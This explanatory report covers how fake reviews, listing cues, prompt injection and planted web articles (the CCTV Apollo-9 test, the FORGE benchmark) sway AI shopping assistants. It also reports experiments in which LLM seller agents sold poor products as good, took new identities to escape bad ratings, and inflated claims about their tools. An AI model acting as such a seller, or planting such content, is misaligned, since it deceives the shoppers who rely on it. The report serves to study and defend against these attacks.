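Sellers in the Facebook groups drew on the same limited pool of reviewers, so Amazon could trace them through the reviewers their products shared. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) looked for shared reviewers among the products from the Facebook groups and the 2,714 competitors.

Researchers drew a network in which a line joins two products if at least one person has reviewed both. If a humidifier, a bug zapper and a foot massager each share reviewers with the other two, they form a triangle. Ordinary products form few triangles because their reviews come from millions of customers, while products whose sellers hire reviewers from the same groups form many. The clustering coefficient measures this as the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are joined to each other. A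 second measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for products joined to other well-connected products.

He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. The AUC in the table is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen review buyer higher than a randomly chosen competitor, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUC | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Competitors correctly cleared |
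|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 0.874 | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 0.592 | 60% | 34% | 79% |
| All of these | 0.932 | 86% | 83% | 88% |

Shared reviewers were only slightly more informative than metadata. Their main advantage is that a seller can't easily disguise them. A seller can ask for different wording or spread the reviews over more weeks at little cost, but to avoid sharing reviewers would have to find people who don't review for other sellers in the market, and few such people are for hire. In principle, a seller could use a separate set of accounts for each product, but would then have to keep opening accounts and buying through them.

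Sellers had bought reviews for about a third of the products in this test. At that rate, the formula for the 10,000-account store implies that about 80% of the products the classifier flagged using all the information would have purchased reviews. In a store where sellers bought reviews for 10% of products, the share would be only about 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms could be correct, however, because the seller of a competing product may have bought reviews in a group that nobody was watching.

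Stores seldom have a list of known review buyers to train on, so He and colleagues also tried sorting products without one. They used a program to divide about 65,000 home and kitchen products, with 11 million reviews, into 20 clusters. Two clusters, containing 3.4% of the products, held about 70% of the suspected review buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the suspects were products that the trained classifier had flagged, partly using the same network measures as the clustering.

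Outsiders may be able to use the method too. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data and recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. In a set of Amazon reviews from 2023, they estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase came from networks that looked like organised recruiting. Some of those reviews may be honest, since paid reviewers also buy things for personal use. The company behind an AI shopping assistant could run the same check if it first collected reviews from across the store.

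### Attacks on rivals

He and colleagues saw sellers in the Facebook groups buying only positive reviews. Cost may be one reason. Under the cost formula, a seller who hires someone to buy a rival's $25 product and review it negatively spends $27.37 on the refund, tax and PayPal fee, and the rival gets the proceeds of the sale. A positive review of the seller's own $25 product costs $19.37 if the product costs $15 to make. A negative review also benefits the seller less, because customers who turn away from the rival may choose any of a dozen other products.

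Evidence of attacks on rivals is stronger where a review doesn't require a purchase, but most of it is indirect. He and colleagues cite two studies, neither with direct evidence of one business attacking another. Mayzlin and colleagues (2014) compared hotel reviews on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from paying guests, with those on TripAdvisor, which accepted them from anyone. The differences were consistent with manipulation by the hotels that had the most to gain. Luca and Zervas (2016) treated reviews that Yelp had filtered out as probable fakes and found more of them for restaurants with more close competitors.

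A clearer case comes from Goodreads, where people can rate a book without buying it. According to Themis' *Review Manipulation Patterns*, a novelist lost a publishing deal in 2023 after using fake accounts to raise the rating of their own book and lower those of similar authors. Another author had collected 13 pages of evidence. This is a single incident reported by a compliance firm rather than a research group, but it fits the pattern that rivals are more at risk where attacking them is free. A seller can publish a web page criticising a competitor without buying anything, so the scarcity of nuke attacks on Amazon doesn't show that an assistant that reads the open web is safe from them.

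He et al. warn that if Amazon banned every seller it suspected of buying reviews, some sellers would buy fake positive reviews for their competitors to get those competitors banned. They suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead, which would remove the profit from fake reviews and do less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

### The US rule on fake reviews

He and colleagues collected their data before the United States had a specific rule on fake reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, completed one in August 2024 that took effect in October. Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* lists practices the agency considers illegal, including reviews by people who never used the product and any payment, refund or free product that depends on a positive review. This ban would cover the deals in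 the Facebook groups.

The FTC first used the rule publicly on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). The conduct it objected to included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner on 11 May 2026. They are seeking civil penalties under the rule, among other claims.

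The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). If each fake review counted as one violation, a 1-in-2,700 chance of the full penalty would double the expected cost of the $19.37 review in the earlier example. Sellers probably face a smaller chance than that, because most of the sellers He and colleagues could trace were in China, where a US agency would have trouble collecting.

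The FTC has also become more lenient towards Rytr, whose writing assistant included a tool for generating customer reviews. The agency reopened and cancelled its settlement with the company (DLA Piper, 2025).

### Simulated sellers run by language models

Software may take over some of these sellers' decisions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave as sellers in a market where buyers rate them. Each run lasted ten rounds and had ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2. Products advertised as good had a fixed price of $8, and those advertised as poor had a fixed price of $3. A seller therefore made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a poor one as good.

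In every round, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers, giving them a choice between two plans in each of five situations.

| Situation | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|
| The market is about to close and ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| A seller with many bad ratings can start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about the sellers | 43.4% |
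| A seller can cut prices to build up good ratings quickly | 23.2% |
| New ratings take time to appear | 16.2% |

The sellers cheated less than these answers might suggest. In the runs with interviews, 26% of their units were poor but advertised as good, compared with about 13% in another set of runs without extra safeguards. They also took a new identity about ten times per run. Human sellers sometimes behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback shortly before they left the site.

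The instructions did not tell the models to cheat, but they gave each seller the sole objective of maximising profit and explicitly allowed it to advertise any quality, regardless of what it had made. Ratings had no effect on sales, because the buyers had more than enough money and bought everything on offer. Cheating was always the most profitable choice, so the surprising result is arguably how often the sellers were honest. The ratings came from buyers who had seen the product, and sellers could not fake them. The experiment shows that a language model with a profit goal can detect when a bad reputation will do it little harm, but it provides no direct evidence that such a model would buy reviews.

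Lei and colleagues also tested deposits as a safeguard against false advertising. Sellers could back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. With deposits, the number of falsely advertised units fell from about 46 per run to 14. When sellers received a message about a price war, deposits reduced the number only from about 10 to 8.

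## What sways AI shoppers in mock stores

The sellers in the Facebook groups bought five-star reviews because people are more likely to buy highly rated products. An AI shopping assistant may respond to other signals, and a seller who identified them could fake them instead. Several research groups have looked for these signals by building imitation stores, changing details of the listings, and counting how often a language model picks each product.

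### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store called ACES. Its results page shows eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The model receives a screenshot of the page and a request to choose something that would suit a typical person, and it puts one product in the cart. It can't open product pages, so everything that might sway it is on the screen.

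For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. In each version, they shuffled the products, varied their prices, average ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly assigned three tags, which marked a product as sponsored, endorsed by the store ("Overall Pick") or nearly sold out. Because tags and positions were random, a consistent difference in how often the model chose tagged and untagged products must come from the tag.

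Allouah and colleagues analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = e^U(j) ÷ Σ e^U(k)

Here P(j) is the chance that the model picks product j, and the sum runs over all eight products. Each feature of a listing raises or lowers its score. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the product's odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the tag, its odds become 2.9 to 9, a 24% chance.

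The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. The figures for position, reviews, price and scarcity are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the Overall Pick tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 star | 15% | 20% | 16% |
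| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gets the sponsored tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gets the scarcity tag | 9% (not significant) | 9% (not significant) | 7% |

Raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star helped it more than a 10% price cut did with all three models. With the higher rating, a seller could raise the price without losing market share by 67% with GPT-4.1, about a third with Claude Sonnet 4, and about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

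All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Strong position preferences also remained when the models read a ranked list of product data instead of a page. But an update could reverse a preference, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row in its preview version to favouring the top row in its official release.

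Allouah and colleagues then had a second language model help one seller by rewriting a product's description to appeal to the AI buyer. They gave the model the page and every product's market share, and told it not to invent features. The product's average market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The results behind these averages were uneven. In three quarters of the combinations of product category and model, the new description made no significant difference. In the rest it produced large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini as the shopper. A seller can't easily tell in advance whether a rewrite will work, but can try another with little effort.

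### Putting a price on a sentence

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) defines a cue as anything in a listing that may sway a model's choice. It measures each cue's strength as a price, based on how much extra the model would let the shopper pay. It uses this measure because counting how often a model picks a product stops being informative once the model nearly always picks it.

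Their test starts with two products that match on price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. One listing has an extra sentence, such as a claim about how many customers have bought the product, and the model recommends one of the two. The researchers then raise the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps, up to 26%, and find the premium at which the model picks it only half the time. That premium is the cue's price-equivalent:

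PE = the smallest premium g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the cue when that product costs g more than the other. The cue appears equally often on each product and equally often in the first and second listing.

With GPT-4o, a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones offset a price premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Adding a neutral factual sentence also led the model to choose the pair in nearly every trial when prices were equal, but it stopped choosing that pair at a premium of about 2%. Six kinds of added text won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the premiums they offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

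Modest claims of popularity had little effect. Calling the product popular was worth 0.7% and claiming 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%, while claiming first place and 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. On MovieLens, the first few fake accounts produced most of the effect, but in the mock stores a bigger lie is far more effective and takes no extra effort to write.

An endorsement also had to fit the product. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. With experts suited to coffee machines, the value rose to 21.6%. The segment attack on recommenders similarly linked a horror film to other horror films rather than to popular films in general.

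The table gives the price-equivalents for headphones. In the framing test, one listing stated how many buyers keep the product and the other stated the same fact as the number who return it. Jev is a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Scarcity | Expert recommendation | "Keep" instead of "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
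| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% or less | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 0% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 0% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0% |

A price-equivalent depends on a model's sensitivity to price as well as on the cue, so this table doesn't rank the models by how easily cues sway them. In a simple version of the statistical model, the log-odds of picking the product are a − b × g, where a is the pull of the cue, b is the AI model's sensitivity to price, and g is the price premium in percentage points. The price-equivalent is then a ÷ b. Suppose the cue has a pull of 2 on two AI models, so that both pick the product 88% of the time at equal prices. If the log-odds fall by 0.1 per percentage point of premium for one model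 and by 0.5 for the other, the price-equivalents are 20% and 4%.

According to Buecheler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet's figure for expert recommendations is low because even a small premium outweighed the endorsement, which did sway the model at equal prices. At the other extreme, Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with strong popularity claims at more than double the price. It also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time at a 10% premium, so its result reflects its indifference to price more than the influence of the claims.

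Some values are only bounds. If a model still prefers the product with the cue at the highest premium tested, the true figure is higher, and if the model dislikes the cue at equal prices, the method can't measure how much. A model that always picks the first listing looks indifferent to the cue because it chooses the product with the cue exactly half the time. Buecheler and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of the comparison because it picked the first option in about 97% of trials.

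The exact percentages also depend on the products and the wording. Across six pairs of headphones, the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26%. In a separate test on one pair, the values of twelve truthful versions of the same description ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. Buecheler and colleagues trust the rough size and order of the effects more than the exact figures, which seems right for a test with six pairs of products in each of two categories.

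### Cues that hold across models and cues that flip

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a test bed called ABxLab to compare how 17 models and 30 people chose between pairs of similar products. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. For people, the increase was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The two models that largely ignored ratings, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, chose mainly by the order in which they had viewed the products.

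When the two products had the same rating, price usually determined the choice. Llama 4 Maverick then became 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper one. A larger gap in price or rating had little further effect, so the models seem to follow something close to a rule of choosing the better-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. A seller who fakes ratings may therefore need only a small advantage.

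In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four models. Only ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. Ratings also influenced models in the same direction in ACES and ABxLab, but in ABxLab the models reacted far more strongly than people did.

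Other studies also suggest that ratings aren't the only cue that reliably sways AI shoppers. In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues gave six models lists of ten products and asked for suggestions. They rewrote one description at a time and repeated each test 100 times. Claiming that a product was popular raised its recommendation rate or its place in the list on every model. Among the coffee machines and cameras whose rates changed significantly, the average gain was between 10 and 22 points, depending on the model and category. Products that the models had ranked low gained the most.

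Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, made the test harder for the seller by giving each request a right answer, a product that met all of the shopper's requirements while each alternative missed one. The researchers then added a cue to one of the alternatives. A false claim of high sales reduced the share of correct choices on all four main models, from 84–90% to 56–71%.

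The same benchmark tested prompt injection with an order to buy the inferior product. The order lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 46 points but did not lower that of the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest accuracy of the four models when a listing falsely claimed high sales. A developer can evidently teach a model to ignore orders in a listing without making it more sceptical of false evidence.

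Several cues change direction from one model or test to another:

- **Position.** In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it had viewed first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied how models choose software tools and also found that Claude preferred the second listing while the other models preferred the first.
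- **Scarcity.** At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with few items left in 95% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials and Claude Sonnet in only 19%. No model would pay more than 2% extra for it. In Bias Beware, scarcity reduced recommendations.
- **Discounts.** Announcing a discount got more products recommended in Bias Beware than secretly halving the price did. But the crossed-out prices in Sabbah and Acar's test were unreliable, and flash-sale claims reduced accuracy substantially only for GPT-4o among the four models that Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested.
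- **Expert endorsements.** A claim that Wirecutter, a product-review publication, had made the item its top pick was the strongest cue in ABxLab. In Bias Beware, appeals to authority lowered some models' recommendation rates and raised others'. A named publication may simply be more convincing than a vague reference to experts.

A user's stated preferences can affect some of these responses. Cherep and colleagues found that models followed expert recommendations almost every time when told that the user valued them, and almost entirely ignored them when told that the user didn't trust them. General warnings work less reliably. False sales claims lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points without a warning in its instructions and by 8.5 points with one, but asking models to consider only core product features made little difference in Bias Beware.

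### Who can fake each cue

For a seller, the best cue is one that works on many models and that nobody else controls.

| Cue | Who can fake or supply it | Effect on AI buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of high sales | The seller alone | Usually positive if the claim is strong |
| Praise from experts or publications | The seller alone | Often positive, but it varies widely and can reverse |
| Claimed discounts | The seller alone | Positive in some tests, absent or negative in others |
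| Scarcity and exclusivity | The seller alone | Mostly weak or negative |
| Average rating | The seller with accomplices | Positive on nearly every model, and often large |
| Number of reviews | The seller with accomplices | Positive on all three ACES models |
| The store's endorsement badge | The store | Large and positive on all three ACES models |
| Sponsored label | The store | Negative on nearly every model |
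| Position on the page | The store, which may sell it | Often large, but the best position depends on the model |

Wording is the easiest cue to fake. A seller can't award itself the store's badge, but it can write "best-seller" in the description, and the model may give that claim weight too. Wang found that combining four kinds of praise made two small OpenAI models about 43 percentage points more likely to choose a tool. A single superlative did about as well as a checkable specification.

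However, praise never persuaded those two models to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. It did work when the shortcoming was a number, such as a file-size limit too low for the task. In those cases, stacked praise raised the smaller model's wrong choices from 16% to 51%. Listing capabilities and limits in separate fields, without sales text, raised its correct choices from 49% to 88%.

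Ratings cost more, because the seller has to pay the people who leave them. The products He and colleagues tracked typically had about 45 reviews averaging 4.4 stars. If the store displays a simple average, nine fake five-star reviews would raise such a product to 4.5 stars and would cost about $174 at the earlier figure of $19.37 each. According to the ACES estimates, that tenth of a star could raise the product's share with GPT-4.1 from 10% to 20%. A product with 4,500 reviews would need 900 fakes for the same gain. New products are therefore easier to push with AI buyers, just as little-known films were on MovieLens.

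The strongest cues for AI shoppers come from the store itself. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families in nine imitation marketplaces, where each request had one best product but the store promoted others. The models bought the best product in 78.6% of trials without this promotion and 17.3% with it.

They also tested each method separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning, in the general-retail store. Without steering, the model bought the best product every time. That rate fell to 63% with sponsored placement, 75% with a biased ranking, and 83% with costs that appeared only late in the purchase. The other methods, including scarcity and popularity cues, ratings and badges, each lowered it by at most 10 points. These requests were precise, though, and wording can influence a model more when the shopper asks only for "a good stapler".

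Sponsored placement helped products in CAVEAT, but the sponsored tag hurt them in ACES. These results are compatible because ACES measured the tag's effect separately from position, while CAVEAT's sponsored products also moved up the page. In one test, Li, Epperson and colleagues moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, and purchases rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Prominence did more than get the product noticed, since the model had already visited it in 45 of the 60 trials before the move.

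With all eight methods active, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, its high-effort rate fell from 90% without steering to zero with it. In all 50 failures, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages without looking at the second.

### Text that lowers a product's chances

Most of these experiments measured push attacks, but some cues made AI buyers less likely to choose a product. In *Bias Beware*, presenting a product as exclusive lowered its recommendation rate on all six models. The average drop was 16 to 46 points among the coffee machines and cameras that changed significantly. Scarcity usually had a smaller negative effect. Both cues tended to hurt highly ranked products most, because those had the furthest to fall. In ABxLab, notes that a newer version existed or that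 the buyer couldn't return the item each reduced a product's chances. In Wang's test, the promoted tool lost 26 to 34 points on four of five models when it was labeled as sponsored.

Stores don't normally let one seller edit another's description, so a seller who wanted to use such text against a competitor would have to put it somewhere else, such as a customer review. None of these experiments put the text in a review. They show that negative text can lower a product's chances of being chosen, but not that a rival could plant text that sways a model.

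Bad ratings are easier for an outsider to supply. Just two one-star reviews would lower the average of the product with 45 reviews by more than a tenth of a star, because its 4.4 average is much further from one star than from five. At the earlier cost of $27.37 per negative review, the two would cost about $55. By the ACES estimates, the product's share with GPT-4.1 would fall from 10% to less than 5%.

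Even so, the attacker gains few of the purchases the victim loses. The logit model divides them among the other seven products in proportion to their shares, so a competitor that also started at 10% would gain less than one percentage point. Spending $174 on its own rating would gain it about ten. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that sellers in the Facebook groups bought only positive reviews. If only two products were competing, the attacker would gain everything the victim lost.

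### When every seller optimises at once

Each of these tests changes one listing and leaves the competing listings unchanged. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets all the sellers in a market respond to one another. The products were ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and a language model sold each one. The sellers' only instruction was to get their tool selected more often. They could see every description in the market and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and they could rewrite their own description before each of 19 rounds.

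The buyers were AI agents that needed answers to questions such as what an Amazon product's sales rank was. They saw only the tools' descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

Sellers based on each of the five models tested began to claim that their tools returned more types of data, including some that the tools usually failed to return. Tang, Bai and colleagues call this toolflation. Sellers based on each model operated on both platforms, and in seven of the ten pairings of model and platform, the best tool's share of buyers' choices fell by at least ten percentage points.

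With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild. The buyers still chose tools that worked. In most of these markets, they answered slightly more questions than before because the new descriptions listed more of what the tools could do.

Sellers based on the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, advertised data that their sample output didn't contain and copied the wording of the most popular tools. The descriptions became so similar that buyers chose the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Buyers never chose tools that could answer almost nothing under the original descriptions, but now chose them for between a quarter and two fifths of the questions.

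In a shorter Amazon test, adding one sentence that asked the sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild again. But each seller writes its own instructions and can leave that sentence out. Tang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the marketplace instead publish records of what each tool returns, so that buyers can check the claims.

A shop selling vacuum cleaners can't test every product so easily, but it shows ratings and reviews, which the buyers in this market never saw. If inflated descriptions made all the vacuums sound alike, an AI shopper would probably rely more on the ratings, and each bought review would be worth more to the seller.

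## Fake brands on the web pages that assistants read

In most of the mock stores, a seller could change only its own listing, but on the open web it can plant as many pages as it likes for an assistant to find. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed that planting pages can work even for a product that doesn't exist.

### The Apollo-9 fitness band

CCTV's annual World Consumer Rights Day programme is about dishonest businesses, and one segment in 2026 covered companies that sell generative engine optimization. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries CCTV's own account of a test of one such product. Someone from the industry bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and gave it the details of a fitness band he had invented, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback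 and a rating that ranked the band best in its industry. It then posted two of them through accounts he had set up on self-publishing sites.

Two hours later, he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. Using an article from that morning as its source, the chatbot repeated his invented features, including sensors based on quantum entanglement, and described the band as suitable for older people and health enthusiasts.

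This result is less impressive than it looks, because his question named the product. No honest page about the Apollo-9 existed, so a search for the name could find only planted ones. In a harder second test, the program published eleven articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". He then asked for a good health band without naming any, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

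Some later reports merge the two tests. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models began recommending the band within hours, but in CCTV's account only the answer about the named product came that fast.

TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the broadcast did not identify the chatbots. A demonstration with one product also does not show how often the method fails. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried were not cited, so the method may fail often.

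The chatbot companies played down CCTV's findings. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems, while Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. The articles influenced the answers through search results, which required no change to the model, so Alibaba's reply does not address the problem. Some users still got recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the programme, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Most chatbots later began telling users that the band wasn't real.

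### The companies that sell AI recommendations

The GEO operators in the broadcast openly sold this service. One told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any platform. He had to keep publishing because the chatbots changed every week and a product could lose its place. Three months of such a service cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

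The man who ran the Liqing system, whom CCTV identified only as Li, said that websites charged a few dozen yuan to publish an article. At 50 yuan each, eleven articles would cost about $80, less than half the $174 estimated earlier for nine fake Amazon reviews. The seller also needs no accomplices to buy the product.

According to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an operator typically agrees with the client on which chatbots to target and which questions shoppers are likely to ask, including narrow ones about a product's functions or uses. The operator then writes and places articles tailored to those chatbots and questions. To prove that the service worked, it asks the chatbots the same questions before and after placing the articles, and shows the client that the brand now appears. The service resembles a segment attack in that it aims at one audience.

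Many of the buyers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms and that chatbots would otherwise be unlikely to mention. Makers of health products, cosmetics and specialised appliances are also keen buyers, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. The Amazon sellers that He and colleagues tracked, by contrast, mostly bought reviews to revive products that had been on sale for months.

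Larger companies use GEO too. The Star describes a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm and then came first when people asked several AI assistants to recommend boiler brands. The firm had used AI to write articles and posted them through thousands of accounts. The Star also cites an iiMedia Research estimate that China's GEO industry reached almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than the year before. That figure includes honest work, such as making a company's real product pages easier for a model to read.

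The insider in CCTV's test said there should be many varied articles so that a model can check them against one another. Operators therefore expect assistants to look for agreement between sources, so they publish articles that agree. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research academy, told Beijing Youth Daily that a claim can look like a consensus if many pages repeat it in a tidy format and seem to come from different sources.

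China had no rules specifically for GEO when CCTV aired the programme, but the law professor Xie Yongjiang argued that GEO could already break the country's advertising law, which requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. According to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, China's leaders had made a comprehensive AI law a priority earlier that month. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) reports that the China Advertising Association began working on standards and that platforms such as Xiaohongshu started acting against misleading AI-generated content. Google has extended its spam policy to AI answers.

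Enforcement by the platforms that host the articles is promising in that they can see when thousands of accounts praise the same boiler, which a chatbot can't tell from the ten pages it fetches. But Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had continued under new names such as "source management", and that the broadcast had made more people aware of the trade.

### Smears for sale

Li also offered to run nuke attacks. He told CCTV that some clients could not get their own product to the top but could still plant something damaging about a competitor. In his example, an AI answer has room for five phone brands, or ten at most, and a brand that spends more than 100 million yuan a year on advertising could easily spare a few million for smears.

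His argument is plausible for phones. In the mock stores, a seller gained little from hurting one of seven competitors, because the lost sales were spread among all the remaining sellers. If a few large brands compete for a handful of places, removing one brand helps each of the others more.

Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) describes a similar service for the stock market. An executive at a leading GEO company said that listed firms and their advisers meet GEO operators before publishing their results, to shape the answers chatbots give investors. Operators charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter to place favourable material, suppress criticism and plant damaging claims about competitors. Their sales promise, according to Caixin Global, is to reach 80% to 90% of the investors who ask a chatbot about the results. Nobody has measured how well the smears work.

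Police records confirm that people publish smears on a large scale, but not that the smears change AI answers. Shanghai police arrested two men, Liang and Guo, over false articles about car companies. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) names Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the targets. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in April that the pair ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, and that their software could rewrite existing text into more than 100 articles in five minutes. They published about 700,000 articles, which drew 80 million views.

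The two men made a profit of just over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan per article, so each article must have been very cheap to produce. An earlier report by Internet Info Agency (2026) says that they were trying to attract traffic and mentions no competitor who paid them. Qianlong's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频？* (2026) likewise mentions no paying competitor in 14 cases that China's police ministry published in August. All involved false claims about companies, mostly carmakers, and in two the culprits had used AI to make videos of car crashes. The police attributed ten cases to a wish for attention and four to personal grievances.

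Whatever the motive behind the false articles, an assistant that searched for one of these cars could still have found them. None of the reports addresses whether any assistant did. The evidence for nuke attacks on AI answers therefore consists of operators' offers and a large supply of false material that assistants could find.

### Swapping brands in frozen search results

Researchers can't easily repeat CCTV's test, because publishing fake reviews would mislead real shoppers. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, avoided this by altering saved copies of web pages. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 types of product and service in 15 categories, from screen protectors to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each type, they ran a live web search in Chinese in April 2026 and saved the first ten usable pages.

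They then replaced the main brand on each of the top three pages with an invented one. A page that had praised a real phone now praised a "Lange" phone in the same words, at the same address and in the same place in the results. The model read all ten pages and had to recommend five products. Luo and Chen counted the attack as successful if the invented brand appeared in the model's answer.

The invented brands almost never appeared by accident. When the models read the original pages, none of 275 answers included one. When they had no pages to read, 0.3% of answers did, because a few of the invented names matched ordinary Chinese words or an existing nickname. In the main test, 99% of the answers that named a fake brand put it in the numbered list of recommendations rather than warning people about it.

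All twelve models recommended the fake brand at least some of the time. The table shows how often each one did so and how often it put the brand first.

| Model | Fake brand recommended | Fake brand listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
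| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 | 73.8% | 53% |

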